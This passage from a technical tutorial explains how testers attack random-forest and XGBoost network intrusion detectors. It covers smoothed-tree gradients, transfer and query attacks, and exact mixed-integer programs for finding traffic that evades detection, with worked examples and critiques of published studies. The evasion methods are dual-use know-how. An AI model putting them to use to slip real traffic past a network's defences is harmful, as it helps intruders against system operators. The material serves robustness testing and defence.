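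The rule is also unreliable for transfer attacks. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, computed attacks on a neural network and applied them to a random forest. FGSM scored 19.4% higher than PGD on the study's average measure of transfer. The proposed explanation is that PGD fits its changes too closely to peculiarities of the neural network that the forest doesn't share.

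### Turning the steps into slopes

A tester with the model file can repair the gradient attack by smoothing the trees, attacking the smooth version and checking the result on the real forest. Castiglione and colleagues developed this method for trained tree ensembles. An ordinary split sends a flow entirely to one side. A smoothed split sends a share $q_k$ of it to the high side and the rest to the low side:

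$$q_k(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{x_j-t_k}{\tau\,\sigma_j}\right)}.$$

Here $t_k$ is the threshold at node $k$, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data, and $\tau$ (tau) is the temperature. This S-shaped function, called a sigmoid, divides the flow equally at the threshold and gets closer to the original step as the temperature falls.

A smoothed flow reaches every leaf with some weight, and the weight of a path is the product of the shares along it. The smoothed score of a forest with $T$ trees is therefore

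$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{\text{paths }p} v_p \prod_{k\in p} q_{k,p}(x),$$

where $v_p$ is the leaf value at the end of path $p$, and $q_{k,p}$ is $q_k$ if the path takes the high side and $1-q_k$ if it takes the low side. Every part of this formula has a derivative. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses the same kind of approximation to compute explanations, keeping the trained tree's structure and thresholds.

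If every standard deviation is 1 and $\tau=1$, Tree C in the example forest divides the attack flow among its three paths as follows.

| Path in tree C | Weight | Leaf value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ above 5 | 0.953 | 0.9 | 0.857 |
| $r$ at most 5, $w$ below 2 | 0.035 | 0.7 | 0.024 |
| $r$ at most 5, $w$ at least 2 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The smoothed outputs of trees A, B and C are 0.828, 0.639 and 0.883, so the smoothed forest's score is 0.783, compared with 0.867 for the real forest. The smoothed score has a slope of 0.026 in $r$, −0.039 in $s$ and −0.002 in $w$. The slope in $w$ comes from the 4.7% of the flow that takes the low side of tree C's first split, where the tree tests $w$.

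To lower the score, FGSM reduces $r$ and increases $s$ and $w$. A signed step of 2 gives $r=6$, $s=4$ and $w=3$. The real forest scores this flow 0.467 and raises no alarm. No smaller $L_\infty$ change evades the forest, and every larger step also succeeds. The tester can then undo unnecessary changes by restoring $w$ to 1 and reducing $s$ to 3, which keeps the score at 0.467 and gives the evasion found earlier by hand.

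At $\tau=1$, the smoothed forest gives the flow with $r=6$, $s=4$ and $w=3$ a score of 0.563, which is still above the alarm threshold. A tester who checked only the smoothed score would have discarded a real evasion. The opposite error occurs at $\tau=2$, where a flow with $r=6.1$, $s=8$ and $w=8$ scores 0.490 on the smoothed forest but 0.667 on the original. The original forest's score determines whether a flow evades, so the tester should check every candidate on the original forest.

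Athalye and colleagues deal with shattered gradients using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the output with the real model and uses a smooth approximation only for the gradient. In their tests on neural networks, using the approximation for both was far less effective or failed altogether. Castiglione and colleagues use a smooth approximation for both and did not test BPDA.

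Neither version is always better on the example forest. Applying BPDA at each split keeps the real decision at tree C's first split, which gives no weight to the branch that tests $w$, so the slope in $w$ is zero. A BPDA step of 2 still evades by changing $r$ and $s$. If $s$ must stay at 2, evasion requires a lower $r$ and a higher $w$. A single step of 3 on the fully smoothed forest changes both and evades. BPDA needs another step because its slope in $w$ stays zero until $r$ has fallen to 5.

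### Choosing the temperature

Tree A alone is enough to show what the temperature does. Its smoothed output is $0.3+0.6q$, and at $r=8$ its slope is $0.6\,q(1-q)/\tau$.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Smoothed output (real output 0.9) | Slope at $r=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.630 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.00000001 |

At $\tau=0.1$, the smoothed tree is almost exact but has practically no slope. At $\tau=10$, it is inaccurate, and its slope is also small because the jump is spread over a wide range. The useful temperatures are in between and depend on how far the flow is from the thresholds that matter.

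The effect of a tiny slope depends on the attack. Castiglione and colleagues add the gradient itself to the flow, so the slope's size sets the step length. If each step equals tree A's slope, moving $r$ from 8 to 6 takes 20 steps at $\tau=1$ and about 8 million at $\tau=0.1$. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic it could work with either slope. But in 32-bit arithmetic, $q$ at $\tau=0.1$ rounds to exactly 1, so the calculated slope becomes zero and FGSM fails again.

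Deep trees make the conflict worse because a path's weight is the product of the shares at its splits. If each split on the real path has a share of 0.9, the correct leaf has a weight of 0.66 after four splits but only 0.12 after 20. Keeping the weight at 0.66 over 20 splits would require a share of 0.979 at each, which would mean lowering the temperature by about 43%. The trees in Bouke and colleagues' intrusion detection forest are up to 20 splits deep.

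Researchers who train trees by gradient descent face the same difficulty. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses temperatures as low as 0.01 to turn a smooth tree into an ordinary one, and notes that such steep sigmoids cause numerical trouble. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes replacing the sigmoid during training with a rescaled softsign, whose slope falls off more slowly. For tree A at $r=8$ and $\tau=0.1$, softsign gives a slope of 0.007, more than 500,000 times the sigmoid's. Its output is slightly less accurate, at 0.886, but the larger slope means softsign may also be worth trying in attacks.

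Castiglione and colleagues chose among four temperatures by trial. In their experiments, a temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001. On credit data, a temperature of 1 did poorly because many changes that evaded the smoothed forest did not evade the real one. A tester can also run the attack at all four temperatures on each flow and keep any result that evades the real forest, since checking a flow takes very little computation.

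### Noise, sampled paths and percentile budgets

Smoothed trees still have nearly flat areas where a search can get stuck, so Castiglione and colleagues add noise at each step by multiplying one feature's value by a random factor close to 1. This may move the flow across a threshold that the gradient alone would not have reached. Multiplying scales the noise to the feature's value, so the same method works for both durations and byte counts. But it has no effect on a value of zero, and many flow features are often zero.

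Computing the full gradient can also take a long time, because the work grows with the number of paths. A tree with four levels of splits has up to 16 paths, and one with 15 levels has up to 32,768. Castiglione and colleagues offer a faster version that draws one path per tree, with probability equal to its weight $P_p$. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla \sum_p v_p P_p(x) = \sum_p P_p(x)\left[v_p\sum_{k\in p}\nabla\log q_{k,p}(x)\right].$$

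The expression in square brackets is the estimate from a single path, and its average over many draws is the true gradient. For tree A at $r=8$ and $\tau=1$, the high path has probability 0.881 and gives an estimate of 0.107. The low path has probability 0.119 and gives −0.264. The weighted average is 0.063, as in the table, but about one draw in eight gives an estimate with the wrong sign. In a forest with many trees, these errors partly cancel.

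The method also sets its budget in percentiles, so one value of $\varepsilon$ can apply to features with different units. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attack may move each feature by up to 20 percentile points, as measured on the training data. Suppose the 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of duration are 0.1, 0.5 and 30 seconds. The attack may then change a duration of 0.5 seconds to any value from 0.1 to 30 seconds.

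Percentiles show how common a value is, but not how hard it is for an attacker to produce. They work especially badly for features with many repeated values. If 95% of flows have a count of zero and the software ranks those zeros at the 95th percentile, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker raise the count from zero to the highest recorded value.

### How well the repaired attack works

Castiglione and colleagues tested the method on forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, and on XGBoost models. The datasets cover credit risk, income and breast cancer, so the experiments don't measure how well the method works on network traffic. The team compared the method with two query attacks. NES estimates gradients from random samples, and GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate promising candidates. The table shows the forests' accuracy in percent with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and lower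 accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | No attack | NES | GenAttack | Smoothed trees, all paths | Smoothed trees, sampled paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71.9 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| Adult Salary | 77.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 95.4 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Random changes of the same size left accuracy at 43.7% on the income data and 89.9% on the cancer data, so the smoothed gradients provide useful directions. The smoothed attack and the two query attacks performed similarly, though GenAttack was slightly stronger on the credit data.

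The smoothed attack's main advantage is speed. Using all paths, it ran more than ten times faster than NES and over 100 times faster than GenAttack. Sampling paths instead made it another two to eight times faster. Adding noise usually made the attack more effective. On the credit data, noise with $\varepsilon=0.5$ lowered the forest's accuracy from 25.9% to 23.6%, although results varied by more than 12 points between test runs.

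On XGBoost with the credit data, the smoothed attack was weaker than GenAttack, a query attack. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it left an accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 25.4% for GenAttack. Adding noise to the smoothed attack lowered accuracy to 36.3%. A query attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the warning signs above, so smoothing had not fully repaired the gradient. Castiglione and colleagues warn that their method may miss weaknesses and wrongly suggest that a model is robust.

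## Attacks that do not read the trees

Smoothing a forest requires the model file. Two other kinds of attack work around the forest's lack of a gradient without reading its trees. A transfer attack uses the gradient of a different model. A query attack sends modified flows to the forest and uses the scores or labels it returns.

Either kind of attack can prove that a forest is weak, because a flow that evades the forest is a counterexample however the tester found it. A failed attack proves much less, because a white-box attacker can use the thresholds and leaf values that these attacks ignore and may find an evasion they missed.

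### Taking the gradient from another model

In a transfer attack on the example forest, the linear detector from the explanation of FGSM can serve as the substitute. A step of 1.5 in every feature is just enough to stop the substitute's alarm. It gives $r=6.5$, $s=3.5$ and $w=2.5$, which the forest still scores at 0.667 because the packet rate is above 6. A step of 2 gives $r=6$, $s=4$ and $w=3$, which the forest scores at 0.467. This second flow transfers because it is well past the substitute's boundary.

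A bigger step doesn't always help. Suppose the substitute used only the two packet sizes. Its derivative with respect to $r$ would be zero, so FGSM would leave the rate at 8 whatever the budget. The forest's score could not fall below 0.667, and the attack would fail, even though a change of 2 is enough to evade the forest. The attack transfers when both models use the same features in the same direction. Training them on the same data makes that more likely, but a real attacker may not have that data.

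*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is the largest recent test on network traffic. It uses 6.3 million flows, with 20 types of attack, from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several public datasets in one NetFlow format. Alatawi ran eight adversarial attacks on a neural network with two hidden layers, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on that network and 14 other models. Two of the eight, ZOO and HopSkipJump, are query attacks, but they queried only the neural network. The random forest had 100 trees of unlimited depth.

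On unmodified flows, the forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 and caught 97% of attacks. On a test set with 230,879 unmodified attack flows and 205,224 modified ones, these figures fell to 0.82 and 65%. Because the 65% includes the unmodified attacks, the forest caught a smaller share of the modified ones. The share of modified flows that each model caught can be calculated from the class sizes to within about two percentage points.

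| Model | Unmodified attacks caught | Attacks caught in the mixed set | Modified attacks caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the substitute) | 92% | 57% | 18% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 29% |
| Single decision tree | 97% | 69% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 48% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 87% | 75% |

About 71% of the modified flows therefore evaded the forest, not far below the 82% that evaded the network they were made for. Averaging many trees gave no protection here, since a single tree did slightly better. The same calculation gives an average success rate of about 56% across all 15 models. This agrees with the paper's results section, but the abstract gives 41%.

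Alatawi also ranks the models by a robustness index,

$$\text{RI} = \frac{BA + F_1 - ASR + 1}{3},$$

where $BA$ is the balanced accuracy and $F_1$ the F1 score averaged equally over the classes, both on the mixed set, and $ASR$ is the share of modified flows that evade. The forest's index works out at 0.66, slightly below the average of 0.68, and LightGBM's at 0.85. The index counts each evasion more than once, because an evasion also lowers the balanced accuracy and the F1 score. A detector that raised an alarm on every flow would get 0.58, more than two of the 15 models, so the separate figures are more informative.

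The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of model. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool (which estimates the shortest way across a model's boundary) had median success rates of 82% to 88%. The two versions of the C&W attack did worse. One averaged 47%, and the other had an even lower median. C&W looks for small changes, so its flows may stop just past the substitute's boundary, like the flow with $r=6.5$ above. DeepFool also looks for small changes, though, so this can't fully explain the difference.

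These rates don't measure the danger to a working network. Alatawi changed normalised feature values without enforcing protocol rules. The paper names the attack software but gives no perturbation budgets. All the models also learned from the same training data, which makes attacks more likely to transfer between them.

The modified flows were also easy to recognise. A classifier trained on them identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced a flow. Alatawi's best defence, an ensemble trained to recognise modified flows as a third class, reduced the average success rate to 3%. Its training flows came from the same eight attacks on the same network, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who uses another method or keeps the traffic realistic.

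The transfer rate was even higher in a study of card payments. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM with a budget of 2.2 against a logistic regression model. They then tested 36 fraudulent transactions that evaded it on a random forest trained on the same data. The forest missed 34, or 94%. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%. Most of the features are principal components, which are mixtures of the original columns, so a fraudster could not set them one by one. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random changes of the same size, so it doesn't show how much the logistic regression gradient contributed.

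The attack on the logistic regression has another problem. The model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 as the budget grew to 2.2, then stayed at 0.56 for larger budgets. On a linear model, every increase in the budget lowers the fraud score further, and a large enough step must change every decision, so something other than the model must have limited the attack. Fok and colleagues instead take the plateau as the limit of what FGSM can do.

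### Searching with scores

A tester who can query the forest doesn't need a substitute. The simplest query attack is SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). It works as follows on a flow record.

1. Pick a feature at random that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Raise it by a fixed step and query the score. If the score falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, lower the feature by the same step from its original value and query again. If the score falls, keep that change.
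4. If neither change helps, leave the feature alone. Continue until the flow evades or no features remain.

After $T$ attempts with step $\varepsilon$, the $L_2$ distance from the original flow is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$.

On the example forest, a step of 2 succeeds. Raising $r$ to 10 does not change the score, lowering $r$ to 6 cuts the score to 0.667, and raising $s$ to 4 cuts it to 0.467. A step of 1 fails because it can raise $s$ to 3 but cannot lower $r$ to 6.

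Success can also depend on the random order in which the attack tries the features. Suppose $s$ must stay at 2 and the step is 3. If the attack tries $r$ first, the score falls to 0.6, and raising $w$ to 4 then lowers it to 0.4. If it tries $w$ first, neither direction changes the score, so the attack drops $w$ and ends at 0.6 with the alarm still on. The attack thus fails half the time, although an evasion exists.

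SimBA assumes a continuous confidence score and was tested on neural networks that classify images. For individual pixels, 73% of the sampled directions lowered the score when added or subtracted. A forest lacks this regularity, because a step that crosses no threshold leaves the score unchanged and gives the attacker no information.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a random square of pixels, keeps the change if the model's loss rises, and repeats. Each change uses the full budget, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, as described in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022). A flow record has no rows of pixels, so the attack changes a group of columns instead.

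Full-budget steps work well against a forest. With a budget of 2, they change the attack flow's packet rate to 6 or 10 and its forward packet size to 0 or 4. One of these four combinations evades the example forest, so a random choice succeeds a quarter of the time. A flow drawn uniformly from the whole range between those values would almost never evade it, because its rate would have to be exactly 6. But long steps can skip over an evasion. If a forest gave low scores only to rates between 6.5 and 7.5, an attack that tried only 6 and 10 would miss them.

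*ZOO* (2017) introduced a different kind of score-based attack, designed for neural networks. It uses finite differences to estimate the derivative for one feature at a time, then follows the estimate. On a forest, most of these estimates are zero, for the reason given in the previous section.

### Searching with labels alone

Some systems reveal only whether they raised an alarm. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn that yes-or-no answer into a number that an attack can reduce gradually. For a direction $\theta$, they define

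$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right) \ne f(x)\right\},$$

where $f$ is the label. This is the distance from the flow to the nearest change of label in that direction. The attack finds it by moving outwards until the label changes and then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary.

In the example forest, a direction that raises $s$ by 1 for every 2 it lowers $r$ reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.24. If the direction raises $s$ by 1.1 instead, the distance is 2.28. A small change in direction changes the distance slightly, even though the label has no slope, so the attack can compare nearby directions and turn towards the one with the shorter distance.

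Cheng and colleagues used this method to attack boosted trees and found evading inputs within 30,000 queries. Their proof that the search converges assumes a smooth boundary. A forest's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles, so the proof doesn't cover it.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a search that moves along the boundary. It starts from an input that already has the label the attacker wants, which *Back in Black* (2021) obtains by adding random noise until the label changes. A recorded benign flow also works. A binary search along the line from the benign flow ($r=2$, $s=6$, $w=5$) to the attack flow finds the boundary at $r=6$, $s=3.33$ and $w=2.33$.

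The attack then queries the forest with many small random changes to that point. Flows with a slightly lower rate raise no alarm, and those with a slightly higher rate do. Small changes in $s$ and $w$ make no difference. The average of the successful directions therefore points towards a lower rate. The attack takes a step that way, runs the binary search again, and repeats. This estimate works on a forest because the attack makes it at the boundary, where small changes can flip the label.

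The corners can still mislead it. A step of 0.5, followed by another binary search, shortens the $L_2$ distance from 2.75 to 2.51. *PopSkipJump* (2021) gives the standard step as the current distance divided by the square root of the iteration number, so the first step here is 2.75. The binary search after that step meets a different face of the boundary, and the distance grows to 3.83.

| Attack | Feedback | How it chooses a change | Effect of a piecewise-constant score |
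|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | score | estimates a slope over a short step | usually fails, because most estimates are zero |
| SimBA | score | moves one feature by a fixed step | can work if the step is long enough |
| Square Attack | score | moves groups of features by the full budget | works, but can jump over an evasion |
| Cheng and colleagues | label | turns towards a shorter distance | works, without a guarantee of convergence |
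| HopSkipJump | label | samples directions at the boundary | works, but corners can mislead it |

### Three query attacks on forests and XGBoost

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey ran three of these query attacks on random forests and XGBoost models, and ran FGSM and PGD on a neural network. They used UNSW-NB15, a set of phishing web addresses, IoT traffic from NF-ToN-IoT and encrypted traffic from HIKARI-2021. On the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, both ensembles had 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 for the random forest and 6 for XGBoost.

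They measured accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature and averaged it over the range. They call this average a robustness index too, but it is unrelated to Alatawi's formula, and the two are not comparable.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
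| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

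A tester who ran only ZOO would have judged XGBoost almost immune on three of the four datasets. Square Attack exposed the weakness with far fewer queries, using 150 per flow while ZOO used 980 for each budget on the phishing data. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks on XGBoost still averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

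HopSkipJump could mislead a tester just as badly. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's average accuracy was 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack. But Rajhans and Khawarey ran HopSkipJump for eight rounds of 20 samples, which is very few for a record with more than 40 features. To save time, they also ran it on 120 test records instead of 300.

To test whether ZOO fails because it has too few queries, the paper let it test more features per round and take up to 200 steps instead of 20. XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing data didn't change in either experiment. The paper concludes that the flat score causes the failure, which is probably right, but it does not report varying the length of the finite-difference step. That setting is the most likely to matter, because a longer step would cross more thresholds.

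ZOO did better against the forests than against XGBoost, which the paper attributes to averaging making a forest's boundary smoother. But a forest's score is piecewise constant, just like XGBoost's. Another possible reason is that the forests had deeper trees, and so probably more thresholds for a short step to cross.

They also suggest that ZOO works better on forests when there are fewer features, comparing 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, which has ten features, with 0.949 on UNSW-NB15. But their main table gives 0.806 for UNSW-NB15, and the lowest figure, 0.654, is for HIKARI-2021, which has 83 features.

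The accuracy curves show that under Square Attack on UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy is close to zero at budgets above 0.167 standard deviations. Evasion alone couldn't lower it that far, because a detector that missed every attack would still be right about benign flows. The attack must also have made benign flows set off alarms, which an intruder has little reason to do. On the two datasets with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, an accuracy of 0.5 could mean that every attack evades detection or that every benign flow raises an alarm. The published averages therefore show that small changes can make these models misclassify flows, but not how often attacks evade detection.

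### Retraining and explanations in the same experiments

Rajhans and Khawarey also used Square Attack to make modified training examples. They added one of these for every four original examples and retrained the models. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. The forest's average on UNSW-NB15 rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy was still only 0.32 at a budget of 0.167 and 0.07 at 0.3. On the phishing data, the forest's average fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

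The UNSW-NB15 forest's gain was specific to the attack used in retraining. Its average accuracy rose by 0.006 under ZOO and not at all under HopSkipJump. XGBoost improved under all three attacks on UNSW-NB15, by 0.045 to 0.081, which is better evidence that retraining moved the decision boundary usefully. Neither result shows how the retrained models would perform against an attacker who reads their new thresholds.

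The last part of the study asks whether an attack changes the TreeSHAP explanation of a flow. Rajhans and Khawarey measured the average change in the attributions, $\bar D(\varepsilon)$, at each budget and summarised it as an explainability stability index:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon.$$

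Under ZOO, the forests scored between 0.140 and 0.287 and the XGBoost models between 0.056 and 0.159. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to change a prediction can still mislead an analyst who reads the explanation.

That may be true, but the index can't establish it. Dividing by the largest change leaves only the shape of the effect. If the attributions change in proportion to the budget, the index is 0.5, whether the largest change is 0.001 or 0.5. A low value means that most of the change happens at small budgets, and that change could be tiny. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index is relative. The ranking of the models is not stable either. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scored 0.176 and the forest 0.093. Under ZOO, the forest had the higher index for all five random seeds on UNSW-NB15 but for only three on NF-ToN-IoT.

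### Whether an outsider can query a detector

All the query attacks assume that the attacker sees the detector's answer. An intrusion detector normally sends its alarms to the operator, so an outsider who sends a modified flow learns neither the score nor the label. If the system also blocks suspicious connections, the outsider learns more by noticing which connections fail. Even then, the system detects each unsuccessful query as an attack. A search that needs 150 queries may set off dozens of alarms before it succeeds, and one that needs 30,000 would be hard to overlook. An attacker who has a copy of the trained detector can query it in private and see its answers without alerting the operator.

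Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, argue that many supposedly black-box attacks assume unrestricted access of this kind. Their proposed method infers a detector's reactions from signs such as response time and lost packets. It makes small changes to traffic and uses statistical tests to find which features are associated with changes in those signs. The tests identified duration, packet count, and byte and packet rates. Changing such features reduced the accuracy of a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 99.25% to 48%, and its recall from 97% to 44%.

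Their method needs more access than they claim. Three of the signs are processor load, memory use and processing delay, which an attacker could normally measure only on the machine that runs the detector. The signs may also reveal little about the forest. More packets per second put more load on any network device, whatever its classifier does with them. A forest needs only microseconds to score a flow, and a detector that works on a copy of the traffic doesn't delay the original packets.

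By the formula used earlier, the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 13% of the test flows before the modification and 50% after it, so the two results don't describe the same test. The figures after the modification also imply false alarms on about 48% of benign flows, which suggests that the experiment modified benign traffic too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an outsider can find a forest's weak points without seeing its output.

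The same researchers reassess the practicality of attacks in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025). They warn that frequent probing can set off alerts, and that transfer often fails on network traffic because feature distributions differ between networks. But they now call query attacks "moderately feasible", whereas they rated their feasibility as low in the earlier paper. Neither rating is based on measurements from a working network.

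These obstacles don't apply to testers, who have the forest and can query it as often as they like. At the speeds Bouke and colleagues measured for their forest, 150 queries take less than six milliseconds. A tester who also has the model file can read the thresholds instead of guessing them. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) found that a search using the structure of the trees produced smaller evading changes than label-only attacks did.

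## Attacks that read the trees

A tester who reads the thresholds and leaf scores from the model file can search for an evading flow by choosing one leaf in each tree. A single flow must be able to reach all the chosen leaves, and their scores must add up to less than the alarm threshold. An exact solver finds the closest evading flow or proves that none exists. It can take too long on large forests, so researchers have also developed faster methods with weaker guarantees.

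### The exact program

Kantchelian and colleagues write the puzzle as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. They solve it with Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver.

The program for the example forest has four yes-or-no variables, one for each threshold. All four are 0 for the attack flow, which has $r=8$, $s=2$ and $w=1$.

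| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $r$ is at most 6 |
| $p_2$ | $r$ is at most 5 |
| $p_3$ | $s$ is at least 3 |
| $p_4$ | $w$ is at least 2 |

A rate of at most 5 is also at most 6, so the program needs the constraint $p_2 \le p_1$ to keep the two tests on $r$ consistent.

Each leaf also has a variable, which equals 1 if the flow ends there. Tree A has $a_1$ (score 0.9) and $a_2$ (0.3), tree B has $b_1$ (0.8) and $b_2$ (0.2), and tree C has $c_1$ (0.9), $c_2$ (0.7) and $c_3$ (0.1). The following constraints connect leaves and tests:

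$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1+a_2&=1, & a_2&=p_1,\\
b_1+b_2&=1, & b_2&=p_3,\\
c_1+c_2+c_3&=1, & c_2+c_3&=p_2, \qquad c_3\le p_4\le 1-c_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equations on the left make one leaf per tree active, and those on the right ensure that it is the leaf the tests lead to. In tree C, for example, $c_3 \le p_4$ allows the 0.1 leaf only if $w$ is at least 2. If $r$ is above 5, then $p_2$ is 0, both low-rate leaves are off, and $p_4$ can take either value because the tree doesn't test $w$ on that path. Only the test variables need to be declared as whole numbers, because once they have values, the constraints force every leaf variable to 0 or 1. This leaves the solver with fewer variables to try values for.

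To evade detection, the leaf scores must add up to less than 1.5. Solvers don't accept strict inequalities, but no combination of leaves in this forest has a sum between 1.4 and 1.5, so the constraint is

$$0.9a_1+0.3a_2+0.8b_1+0.2b_2+0.9c_1+0.7c_2+0.1c_3 \le 1.4.$$

The objective is the distance. The closest flow in any cell moves each feature only as far as the threshold it has to cross. Lowering $r$ to 6 moves it by 2, and lowering it to 5 moves it by 1 more, so the $L_1$ distance is $2p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4$. The $L_0$ distance is $p_1+p_3+p_4$, because lowering $r$ from 6 to 5 doesn't change another feature. For $L_\infty$, the program minimises an extra variable $b$ subject to $2p_1+p_2\le b$, $p_3\le b$ and $p_4\le b$.

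Replacing some of the leaf variables turns the score constraint into

$$0.6p_1+0.6p_3+0.2c_2+0.8c_3 \ge 1.2.$$

If $p_1$ is 0, then $p_2$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are also 0, and the left side is at most 0.6. The rate must therefore fall to 6 or lower, which contributes 0.6. The other 0.6 can come from $p_3$ or from $c_3$, but $c_2$ contributes too little. So there are two basic ways to evade the forest, and every other evasion adds unnecessary changes to one of them.

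| Variables set to 1 | Evading flow | Score | $L_\infty$ | $L_1$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$, $p_3$ | $r=6$, $s=3$, $w=1$ | 0.467 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_4$ | $r=5$, $s=2$, $w=2$ | 0.400 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The smallest distances are 2 under $L_\infty$, 3 under $L_1$ and 2 under $L_0$, where the two flows tie.

A solver reaches the same answer by branch and bound. It first lets the test variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. For the example forest under $L_1$, that bound is 2.71. The solver then repeatedly picks a variable and solves the problem with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1. It discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the best flow found so far.

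### Traffic rules as constraints

A tester can add limits on what the attacker may change. Setting $p_3=0$ keeps $s$ below 3 and raises the smallest $L_\infty$ distance to 3. Setting $p_4=0$ as well leaves no solution, which proves the "none exists" entry in the earlier table for an attacker who controls only $r$.

The program can also prevent the impossible records with two destination ports. Suppose $K$ columns of zeros and ones encode a category, and $q_i$ equals 1 when column $i$ is 0. Kantchelian and colleagues add the constraint

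$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i = K-1,$$

which allows exactly one column to be 1.

Arithmetic identities take more work. The test variables record only which interval a feature lies in, so the tester has to add variables for the feature values themselves. Sums then fit into a linear program directly, and the tester can turn products, such as packet count = rate × duration, into sums by taking logarithms.

### Proofs and timeouts

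To test a fixed budget, the tester adds a limit on the distance. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1.5, the constraint $2p_1+p_2\le 1.5$ forces $p_1$ to 0, so the score can't fall far enough. The solver finds the program infeasible, which proves that no flow within the budget evades the forest. The proof covers only the attack flow, features, distance and rules in the program.

Testers can summarise such proofs as certified detection, the share of attack flows for which they have proved that no permitted change evades the detector. Timeouts don't count towards this share. If the solver finds evasions for 20 of 100 attack flows, proves that none exist for 70 and runs out of time on 10, certified detection is 70% and the true evasion rate is between 20% and 30%. Excluding the timeouts would give an evasion rate of 22%, but this assumes without evidence that they resemble the solved cases.

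### Why forests are hard and single trees are easy

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a forest. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and solving it means finding values that satisfy all of them. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables and outputs 0 if they break the clause and 1 otherwise. (The original proof uses other leaf values to the same effect.) Some input makes every tree output 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

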